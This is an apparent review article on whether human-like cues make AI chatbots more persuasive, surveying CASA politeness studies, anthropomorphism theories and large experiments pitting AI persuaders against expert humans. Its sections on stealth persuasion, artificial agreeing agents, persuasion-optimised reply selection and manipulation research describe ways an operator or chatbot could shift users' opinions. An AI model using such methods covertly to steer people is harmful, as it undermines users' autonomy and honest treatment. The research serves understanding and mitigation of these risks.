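# Human-like AI and persuasion: how social cues influence people, and what scale adds

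## Persuasion, human-like cues and how their effects are measured

A social agent is a robot, chatbot, voice assistant or on-screen character that converses with people. Designers often give social agents names, faces, voices and friendly manners, which has raised the concern that a machine that resembles a person may influence people much as another person would. A second concern is scale, since more than a billion people now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An operator, meaning the company, government or other body that decides how an AI system behaves towards its users, can hold millions of conversations at once and might use them to move public opinion.

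Researchers in robotics, marketing, psychology, political science and philosophy all study these questions, but they use different terms and measures. A study of whether customers like a chatbot and an experiment on whether voters change their minds may both be treated as evidence about "AI influence", even though they measure different things.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing a person's attitude, belief or behaviour through communication, while leaving that person free to refuse. In psychology, an attitude is a general evaluation of something, such as a policy or a make of car. The condition about freedom is part of Daniel O'Keefe's definition, which *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) adopts as representative. O'Keefe also requires intention, so someone who changes a listener's mind by accident has not persuaded them. When the speaker is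 a machine, the intention usually belongs to the people who wrote its instructions, who in an experiment are the researchers.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing their ability to weigh reasons. Some researchers count it as a kind of persuasion rather than a separate category. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) includes both rational persuasion and manipulation under persuasion, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) does the same. A chatbot that these papers call "persuasive" may therefore be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client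 about their body.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most of their accounts into three kinds, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. All three have trouble with ordinary cases. For human-like machines, the difficult case is charm. A charm offensive looks manipulative even when it involves no trick, but dressing up for a job interview also relies on something other than reasons, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. It is similarly unclear whether a chatbot's friendly voice is manipulative.

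Whether persuasion is concealed also matters. Overt persuasion is a conversation openly devoted to changing someone's mind on a topic. In stealth persuasion, the operator slips arguments into conversations about other things without telling the user. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition stealth persuasion is manipulative even if every argument is sound.

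### Human-like cues and anthropomorphism

A human-like cue is a feature that makes a social agent resemble a person. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits to the machine. Designers control the cues but not the attribution, and as Reani, He and Bao (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, two people can find the same interface human to different degrees. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* reports that nonverbal cues on their own make a chatbot seem less human. Social presence, another user reaction, is the feeling of being with another social being during an interaction.

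In 2019, Feine, Gnewuch, Morana and Maedche drew up a widely used list of 42 social cues. *Software-Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) summarises its four groups: verbal cues such as small talk, visual cues such as appearance and movement, auditory cues such as pitch and laughter, and "invisible" cues such as response time and touch. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) still uses the scheme. It has a drawback for comparing robots with chatbots, because it puts a robot's touch in the same group as a chatbot's pause before replying. The classification below therefore gives cues that depend on a body their own row.

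| Kind of cue | Example in a robot | Example in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | A head with eyes and a mouth | A photograph of a face beside the messages |
| Identity | A human name and a life story | A human name, such as "Alex" |
| Verbal | Small talk before a task | A question about how the user's day went |
| Nonverbal | A laugh or a warm tone of voice | Emoji, or a short delay before the reply |
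| Bodily | A gesture, or a touch on the arm | A nod from an animated figure (a text-only chatbot has no bodily cues) |

Real designs combine several human-like cues. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. One version of their chatbot had a human emoji, the name Alex, a casual tone and a varying response time. As a second factor, they varied its warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. An experiment like this can show the effect of the cues together, but not whether the name or the response time caused it.

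### How a persuasion experiment works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for measuring persuasion. Participants first rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, ChatGPT-4o, which chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same stance again.

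Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so the conversation is the likely cause of any later difference between them. The control conversation accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, since people often answer a question differently the second time. The opening rating makes the estimate more precise by letting researchers compare people who started with the same rating. However, a person who has just heard 15 minutes of argument for a policy may guess which answer the researchers want, and a control conversation about a neutral topic does not correct for that. This is one reason to ask again weeks or months later.

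The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who encountered the persuader and a comparable group who did not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, calculate it as the average opinion after the conversation in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. Behaviour needs other measures. In one of the 2026 experiments, for example, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children.

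The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants information cards that favoured one option, so their effect is what a conversation with the AI adds beyond slanted reading material. The measured effect would probably have been larger if the control group had had a neutral chat instead.

### Reading the numbers

An effect of 8 percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale means that average agreement ended 8 points higher than in the control group, for example at 58 instead of 50. It does not mean that 8 in every 100 people changed sides, since everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. Researchers also use percentage points for shares of people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recoded answers about a policy as votes for or against it,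 so one percentage point there is one voter in a hundred.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 8 points equals 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations. On a question where people nearly agree and the standard deviation is 10, the same 8 points would equal 0.8 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues report a single effect as 0.034 standard deviations, 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and about one percentage point of the hypothetical vote.

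A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The interval for the one-point shift in votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. It includes zero, so the data are consistent with no effect, but they are also consistent with a shift of three points. To show that a difference is negligible, researchers instead choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out a difference at least that large. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this for trust, using a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations.

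Field experiments add a complication because some people in the treatment group never receive the message. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Over eight weeks, the subject came up at least once for 60% of the treatment group. This figure is one part of what researchers call exposure, which covers both the share of people who receive a persuasive message and how often they receive it.

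Velez and colleagues analysed everyone by assigned group, whether or not the message reached them, an approach known as "intention to treat". Comparing only the exposed 60% with the control group could have biased the result, because people who talk to a chatbot about wages probably differ from people who ask it for recipes, and random assignment did not balance that difference. The effect by assigned group depends on both how persuasive the message is and how many people it reaches. If a conversation moves the people who have it by 5 points, 60% of the group have it, and the rest do not move, the effect is 3 points. An operator who wants to shift a whole user base would care about this average effect.

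### Persuasive effect and cue effect

A human-like machine may persuade people for reasons that have little to do with its human-likeness. The cue effect is the extra persuasion that a human-like cue adds when the message stays the same. To measure it, an experiment has to compare two versions of the machine that differ only in the cue.

Suppose three thousand people rate a plan for a new tram line, and their average agreement is 50. A third then chat about cooking, a third discuss the tram with a plain chatbot, and a third discuss it with a chatbot that makes the same arguments under a human name and face.

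| Group (invented data) | Average before | Average after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control conversation | 50 | 50 | – |
| Plain chatbot | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Human-like chatbot | 50 | 59 | 9 |

The human-like chatbot's persuasive effect is 9 points, and the cue effect is 9 − 8 = 1 point. A reader who saw only the first and last rows might credit the name and face with all 9 points, and a reader who saw only the two chatbot rows might conclude that chatbots barely persuade anyone.

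Small cue effects are also hard to detect. If each group has 1,000 people and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their initial answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups is about ±1.96 × 20 × √(2/1000), or ±1.8 points. The interval for the persuasive effect of 9 points is then 7.2 to 10.8, while the interval for the cue effect of 1 point is −0.8 to 2.8, which includes zero. Each group would need more than 3,000 people for the interval around a one-point estimate to exclude zero, so a small experiment that finds no cue effect is weak evidence that there is none.

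It is hard to vary a chatbot's human-like cues while keeping its message the same. Tsai and Chuan (2024), in *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, controlled what each version wrote by using scripted chatbots for the drinks brand Red Bull in Taiwan. A language model composes new replies in each conversation, so an instruction to be warm may change its arguments as well as its tone. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the more human-like chatbots wrote more without being told to. Longer replies could raise claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that density and persuasion tend to rise together. Unless researchers fix the script or count the claims, they can mistake the effect of different content for the effect of a cue.

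### Trust, liking and perceived humanness

Much of the research on human-like machines measures outcomes other than persuasion. Reani and colleagues measured trust in a financial adviser chatbot and how risky its advice seemed. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a trust game, in which participants decide how many points to hand over to the AI. Tsai and Chuan asked how warm and entertaining the chatbot seemed and how much people liked the brand. Liking for the brand comes closest to persuasion, since it is an attitude the chatbot is meant to promote. But every group in their study interacted with a chatbot, so comparing the groups can show how the cues affected brand liking, but not how much the chatbot persuaded people overall.

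Trust and liking may well be steps towards persuasion, so they are worth measuring, but persuasion still has to be measured separately. People can like a salesman without buying anything, and a lecturer they find cold can still convince them. Perceived humanness is no more reliable as a proxy for persuasion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made an AI write short messages at human speed, people rated it as more human-like but were less persuaded by it.

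Honest evidence and a falsehood can change a person's attitude by the same amount, so the size of the change does not show how it came about. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and look for manipulation separately, in what the model wrote.

### The four views

Researchers disagree about how much human-like cues themselves add to a machine's persuasiveness. Many hold that faces, voices, names and warmth give machines influence because people respond socially to things that behave like people. Others hold that information persuades people and that human-likeness adds little.

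Some worry that an operator who can run millions of chatbot conversations at once could steer public opinion. Others argue that few people have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot unless someone arranges it, so the effect on public opinion stays small however persuasive each conversation is.

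## The case that human-like cues give machines social influence

People responded socially to computer programs long before those programs could hold a sensible conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program for typed conversation whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords in each sentence and applied fixed rules to turn it into a question or a prompt, so a remark about the user's mother might produce a request to hear more about the family. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was troubled that such a simple program could affect people so strongly even when they knew it was only a program.

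The story shows that one person wanted privacy with a machine, but not that the machine could have changed her mind about anything. Researchers who think human-like cues are persuasive need to explain how a social response turns into influence, and they have proposed several ways it might.

### Politeness and reciprocity towards computers

At Stanford University in the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues began to study these responses in experiments. They took a finding from social psychology about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. The research programme became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA.

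One of the central experiments behind the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give a kinder answer when a teacher asks "How did I do?" than when someone else asks about the teacher. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes how Nass and his colleagues recreated this situation with a computer as the teacher. Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and took a 12-question test. The computer then displayed the student's results, along with praise for its own tutoring. Afterwards, the student rated the session on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The ten students who stayed at the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, while the ten who moved gave 4.5. Ratings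 on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that students were telling white lies.

The computer had hardly any human-like cues. It had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I". The students were experienced computer users, and as *Mobile Health Interventions* notes, they denied afterwards that they had been polite.

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass explain such results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked or gave praise was a person, so the brain came to respond to these signals automatically. Reeves and Nass distinguish this response from anthropomorphism, by which they mean a conscious belief that a machine has human traits. They argue that such a belief takes effort and fades when people are tired or distracted. On their account, someone can be polite to a computer while believing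 that it has no feelings. If they are right, reminding users that a chatbot is a machine would do little to weaken its influence.

*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) limits the theory to machines that display enough social cues and that people can treat as the source of a message, not just a channel for one. Attaching toy eyes to a stapler, for example, does not make it a social actor. But nobody has established how many cues are enough, so a defender of the theory can always explain a failed experiment by saying that the machine had too few.

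In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) measured people's behaviour, which is closer to persuasion than politeness in a questionnaire. They had 76 participants look for information with a computer, which gave half of them very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. They then invited the participants to compare colours on a screen, supposedly to help the computer create a palette that matched human vision. Participants could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half worked on the same computer as before and half on a different, identical one.

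Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed at the same computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average, compared with 5.9 for those who moved to another. They also worked longer, 104 seconds compared with 60, and made fewer mistakes. After mediocre results, people who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

Any good mood from the useful results would have carried over to the other computer, so mood cannot explain the difference. But people who had found a machine reliable may have expected further work on it to be worthwhile, which could explain the difference without any sense of obligation. The groups were also small, with about 19 people in each.

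### Fogg's five kinds of cue

BJ Fogg developed these findings into a general account of persuasive technology. In his view, a computer can influence people as a tool that makes a task easier, as a medium that provides an experience such as a simulation, or as a social actor. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) also says that the intention to persuade may come from the designer, from whoever supplies the technology to the user, or from the user, as when someone installs an exercise app to change their own habits.

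Fogg's *Persuasive Technology* (2003) divides the cues that make a computer a social actor into five kinds. Several of the examples below appear in Stibe's summary in *Advancing Typology of Computer Supported Influence* (2015).

| Kind of cue | Examples | How it might influence the user |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Face, eyes, body, movement | An attractive device also seems capable and reliable |
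| Psychological | Personality, feelings, similarity to the user | People warm to what resembles them |
| Language | Spoken language, praise | Praise makes people feel good about its source |
| Social dynamics | Turn-taking, cooperation, returning favours | People follow the customs they follow with each other |
| Social roles | Teacher, doctor, teammate | People defer to the role |

Like Reeves and Nass, Fogg thinks people are hardwired to respond to these cues, and he describes the responses as "instinctive rather than rational".

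Fogg's broad list of cues includes praise and turn-taking, which require no name or face, so even a plain text chatbot provides several cues on the list. This complicates any test of his account. If adding a face to a chatbot has only a small effect, Fogg's followers can reply that the plain version was already a social actor with a large influence. But if every program that converses counts as social, it becomes very hard to separate social influence from the influence of the words themselves.

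### How a cue could change someone's mind

Many accounts begin with social presence, holding that once a face or voice has produced it, users behave as they would in company, paying attention, answering when spoken to and caring about the impression they make. The evidence that cues produce social presence is fairly good, although the effect is small. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, combined 25 studies with 2,498 participants and found a correlation of about 0.17 between human-like cues and social presence, so the cues accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in people's ratings. The correlation with trust was similar. They did not examine persuasion. This explanation would fail if cues reliably raised social presence but left people's attitudes unchanged.

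Liking is a more direct route to influence. People tend to be more open to those they like, and tend to like those who resemble them, praise them or take their side. In 1996, Nass, Fogg and Moon told some participants that they and a computer were on the same team. Gambino and colleagues report that these participants rated the computer more favourably. People also prefer computers that flatter them. These findings do not guarantee that people will accept a computer's advice. The strongest evidence against the liking explanation would be an experiment that made people like one of two machines more, but found that they accepted the same arguments equally often from both.

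Reciprocity depends more on obligation than on affection. After a chatbot repairs someone's spreadsheet, that person might be more willing to agree to a request from it. If they would be just as willing to agree to the same request from an unfamiliar chatbot, a sense of obligation could not be the reason. It is also unclear whether the result of the colour experiment extends to agreeing with a machine about taxes or vaccination. Participants gave the computer only a minute or two of their time and did not have to believe anything new.

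A machine can gain authority from the role it appears to have. In one of the early Stanford studies, which Xu and colleagues summarise, researchers labelled one television a "specialist" because it showed only news or only entertainment, and another a "generalist" because it showed both. Viewers rated the specialist set as more informative. In another study, people judged a computer with a male voice to know more about computers, and one with a female voice to know more about love and relationships. To test whether such cues affect decisions, researchers could give the same title to a good adviser and a bad one. If people followed the better advice and ignored the title, the role would have no influence of its own. Outside experiments, titles often reflect real knowledge, so patients are usually sensible to trust a doctor. That trust becomes dangerous when a chatbot has a doctor's manner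 but no comparable knowledge.

People often conform to the opinions of those around them, and an operator can easily fill a conversation with artificial participants. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested this with 480 people in Japan. Each person discussed their eating habits with an AI persuader in a text chat. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent named Yuu joined as another target of persuasion and expressed doubts at first. In two of these groups, Yuu switched to agreeing with the persuader in the third of five rounds, and in the other it never did. Two groups also began with a friendly chat between Yuu and the participant about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

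| Group (120 people in each) | Change in attitude compared with having no second agent, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Yuu chats first and is later persuaded | +0.27 (not statistically significant) |
| Yuu is persuaded, with no chat first | −0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| Yuu chats first and is never persuaded | −0.36 (statistically significant) |

The main evidence for conformity is the 0.63-point difference between the first and last rows. Participants' acceptance also rose sharply in the round when Yuu gave in. But the persuader was not clearly more effective with Yuu than alone. Having a doubter present reduced persuasion, and most of that loss was recovered when the doubter changed its mind. This gives operators more reason to avoid dissenting agents than to add agreeing ones.

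The friendly chat is closer to a human-like cue, since Yuu used empathy and talked about itself. The chat added 0.43 points when Yuu was later persuaded. But people who had the chat spent longer talking and had already discussed a weak spot in their lifestyle, so friendliness may not explain the whole gain. A language model wrote Yuu's lines, which may also have contained new reasons for eating well. To separate conformity from argument, a further experiment would have to let Yuu agree without giving reasons.

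A cue can also serve as a shortcut when people do not weigh the arguments. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about a message's content. On the peripheral route, they lack the motivation or ability to do so and rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness, the number of arguments or signs that other people agree. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, note that attitudes formed on the peripheral route tend to be less stable.

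Under the model, a friendly voice or a human face should matter most to users who are distracted or indifferent, and its effect should fade sooner than that of a good argument. An equally large and lasting effect among people who studied the arguments closely would be evidence against the model. Those who think human-like cues persuade people can also use the model to explain disappointing experiments, since someone paid to discuss a policy for fifteen minutes probably attends to the arguments more than someone who asks a chatbot a quick question on the bus. To support this explanation, experiments would need to show that the effect of cues grows as attention falls.

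Some psychologists reject the division into two routes. According to the "unimodel", people treat both cues and arguments as evidence, so "she is a doctor" can be a reason to believe something, just as a statistic can. On that view, a person swayed by a cue may still be reasoning, which makes it harder to say that human-like design is manipulative merely because it relies on cues.

### Anthropomorphism and generative AI

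CASA predicts much the same response from everyone, but people clearly differ in how readily they see a machine as human. In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo attribute these differences to three factors. People anthropomorphise when knowledge of humans comes to mind more easily than knowledge of the thing itself, when they want to understand or predict its behaviour, and when they lack human company. The same chatbot should therefore seem more human to a user who is lonely or finds its behaviour puzzling. If neither loneliness nor unpredictability made any difference, two of the three factors would be wrong. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't show that seeing a machine as human makes people easier to persuade.

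In *The Benefits and Dangers of Anthropomorphic Conversational Agents*, a 2025 PNAS article, Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West argue that language models now imitate human conversation so well that warnings against anthropomorphism will increasingly fail. ELIZA's users had to imagine most of its human qualities, but a current model can write with apparent empathy, infer a user's traits from their messages and adapt its style to suit. Peter, Riemer and West call the danger "anthropomorphic seduction", and they ask whether developers should use these abilities or deliberately make their systems less human-like.

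The article presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it treats persuasive writing and human-likeness together. Its strongest point is that human-likeness is part of how a fluent conversational system communicates, so an operator cannot remove it as easily as they could remove a cartoon face.

In Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel's "knowledge-based persuasion model", a generative agent can have knowledge of itself (including its role and personality), the user, and the context (including the topic). This knowledge shapes what the agent says and how it says it. The user then forms attitudes to the agent and to its message, which together determine whether the user is persuaded. Human-like cues enter the model mainly through the agent's personality, manner of delivery and appearance.

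*Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, 2026) reports a first test in which 113 people divided a resource among three options, for example six hours of exercise among cardio, strength and flexibility training. A chatbot named Charlie, which appeared as a humanoid robot in short videos, then argued for whichever option had received least, and participants could revise their choice. Shifts were measured as a percentage of the largest possible shift, so going from one hour of cardio to five counted as 80%. The average shift was 8.6% overall. It was 6.4% with a basic version of Charlie, 11.0% when Charlie had information about the user, 9.3% when it had details of the options, and 10.3% when its instructions gave it an outgoing and assertive personality.

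In the main statistical model, the information about the user and the options had significant overall effects, but the personality did not. This does not show that personality matters less, because its average lies between the other two and the groups contained only 20 to 26 people. Every version had Charlie's name, robot body and gestures, so the experiment cannot measure what they added. The 8.6% also does not isolate the effect of persuasion, because Charlie always promoted the least popular option, and some people might have moved towards it after thinking again, without any conversation.

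The experiment offers some support for the idea that people are more easily persuaded by a machine they like and trust. People who thought better of Charlie also thought better of its messages, and those who thought better of the messages changed their views more. But the researchers measured these attitudes after the conversation, so people may have come to like Charlie because they found its arguments convincing.

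### Does the politeness effect still hold?

Heyselaar's attempt to repeat the politeness experiment is the main challenge to this body of work. She followed the original scripts with 132 participants at a Dutch university, most in their early twenties. People who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.7, as did people who rated it on a different one. The ratings also varied by about the same amount in both groups, so there was no sign of white lies.

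The original difference was about 1.5 standard deviations. Heyselaar's figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations for the new difference. That rules out anything close to the original effect, though a small one could remain. The result is hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's claim that all people respond socially to media, regardless of age or experience. One complication, which Heyselaar acknowledges, is that people used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers shared their data, and so may have been polite on both.

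Defenders of the theory can reply that a plain desktop computer is no longer a good test. Heyselaar herself suggests that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new to people, so chatbots and robots could produce it now but not later. In support, she cites evidence that people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. These examples fit poorly, since few people were used to chatbots in 2003 or to robots in 2021. A later study, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found the effect among people aged 43 to 51 but not among those aged 18 to 29. It attributes this to younger people having become used to social cues from computers. But people in their forties have also used computers for decades, so the difference may depend on the technology people grew up with.

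Another version of the reply relies on human-likeness instead of novelty. A modern chatbot answers what the user wrote, and a robot has a body, so both provide far more human-like cues than the 1994 tutor. Studies of newer devices give mixed results. People have rated a phone more kindly after using it themselves, but Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) failed to find a similar effect with robots, according to FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a database of replications. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-repeat of a 2019 experiment, a conversational style still increased a chatbot's social presence, although the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

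Gambino and colleagues suggest a different revision, in which people who have used talking machines for years may have developed habits specific to machines and follow them as automatically as earlier users followed habits from dealing with people. Someone might thank a voice assistant by reflex and still ignore its recommendations. If so, researchers can no longer predict a machine's influence from findings about persuasion between people, and have to measure each cue's effect directly.

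## The case that information persuades and human-likeness adds little

Other researchers attribute a chatbot's influence to the information it gives people. A language model can draw on more facts about tax, vaccines or railways than any canvasser remembers, and it can write a page of relevant ones in seconds. On this view, people change their minds because they have read many reasons to do so. Giving the chatbot a name, a face or a friendly tone would make little difference if the reasons stayed the same.

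Researchers can test whether persuasion depends on information by taking the facts out of a conversation and leaving the rest. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people in which GPT-4 tried to talk participants out of conspiracy theories. The chatbot still weakened their beliefs when they knew it was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, and when it kept its answers short. It had no effect when the researchers told it to persuade without presenting any counterevidence, although it could still reply fluently and politely. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that chatbots arguing for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland became far less persuasive when they could not use facts.

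*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes the opposite test, in which the chatbot still gave evidence but was introduced as an expert or made to sound more like a person. Neither change noticeably weakened its effect, and the researchers credit the evidence for its success. However, this result does not rule out a small gain from either change.

### Model size, training and prompting

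The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues are the broadest comparison of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Across three studies, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the models had information about the user.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
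|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training by its developer | 3.5 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

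To build the software in the third row, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that the separate model rated most persuasive. With this help, a small open model became at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

The comparison of instructions bears most directly on human-like cues. In each conversation the chatbot followed one of eight strategies, several of which came from research on how people persuade each other. These included storytelling and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws out the other person's views and listens to them before making any argument. The instruction to provide information worked best, while deep canvassing did worse than giving the chatbot no strategy. This counts against the view that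 attentive listening is the main source of a chatbot's influence. But the chatbots may have been poor at deep canvassing, and drawing out someone's views leaves less time for argument in a conversation that lasts nine minutes on average.

The strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims also tended to persuade more, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested, and 75% among models that companies had trained for release. The researchers assigned the strategies at random, but not the number of claims, so other features of a strategy could account for part of the relationship.

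### Personalisation

Personalisation might help whether persuasion depends on information or on human-likeness, because a persuader who knows the listener could choose more relevant facts or build a closer rapport. The evidence is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones, including on what people would pay or donate. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored political messages over a generic one.

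Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' large sample helps reconcile these results. They gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender, ideology and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point. A smaller experiment could easily miss an effect of that size, or overestimate it by chance. The estimate also excludes the adaptation that happens in any conversation, since even a chatbot with no personal data can respond to an objection the user has just typed.

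Personalisation may matter more for how people feel about a chatbot, but the evidence for that is also mixed. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to it and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

### AI against expert human persuaders

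If human-likeness were a major source of persuasion, real people should be more persuasive than chatbots. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to tell whether either was more persuasive overall. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then ran four experiments in 2025 and 2026, in which humans and AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the three experiments on attitudes their strategy was to provide information.

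| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | The best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues; typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
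| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 further hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which was not statistically significant. The most persuasive individual among the laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments.

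In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that results from such small sums may not generalize well to larger donations. The experiment also cannot show that information made the difference. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, but participants also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable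 to talk to than the canvassers.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment provides the strongest evidence that the AI's lead did not come from human-likeness. In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore created a version of the AI whose replies were delayed by about 92 seconds on average and averaged 55 words. They randomly assigned participants to this version, the normal AI, a coached debater or a control conversation.

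The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one, which erased the AI's lead over the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with both versions lasted about the same number of turns, so people did not lose patience and leave early.

After the conversation, participants rated their partner on several 100-point scales.

| Rating | Change when the AI was slowed |
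|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments | −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | −11.8 |
| How well the participant felt understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| Human-likeness | +7.5 |

The slowed AI was more human-like but less persuasive than the normal version, so seeming human cannot explain why the normal version did so well. Human-likeness may still have had some effect. If it had added one point to the slowed AI's persuasiveness while the other changes removed 5.2, the net loss would still have been 4.2 points.

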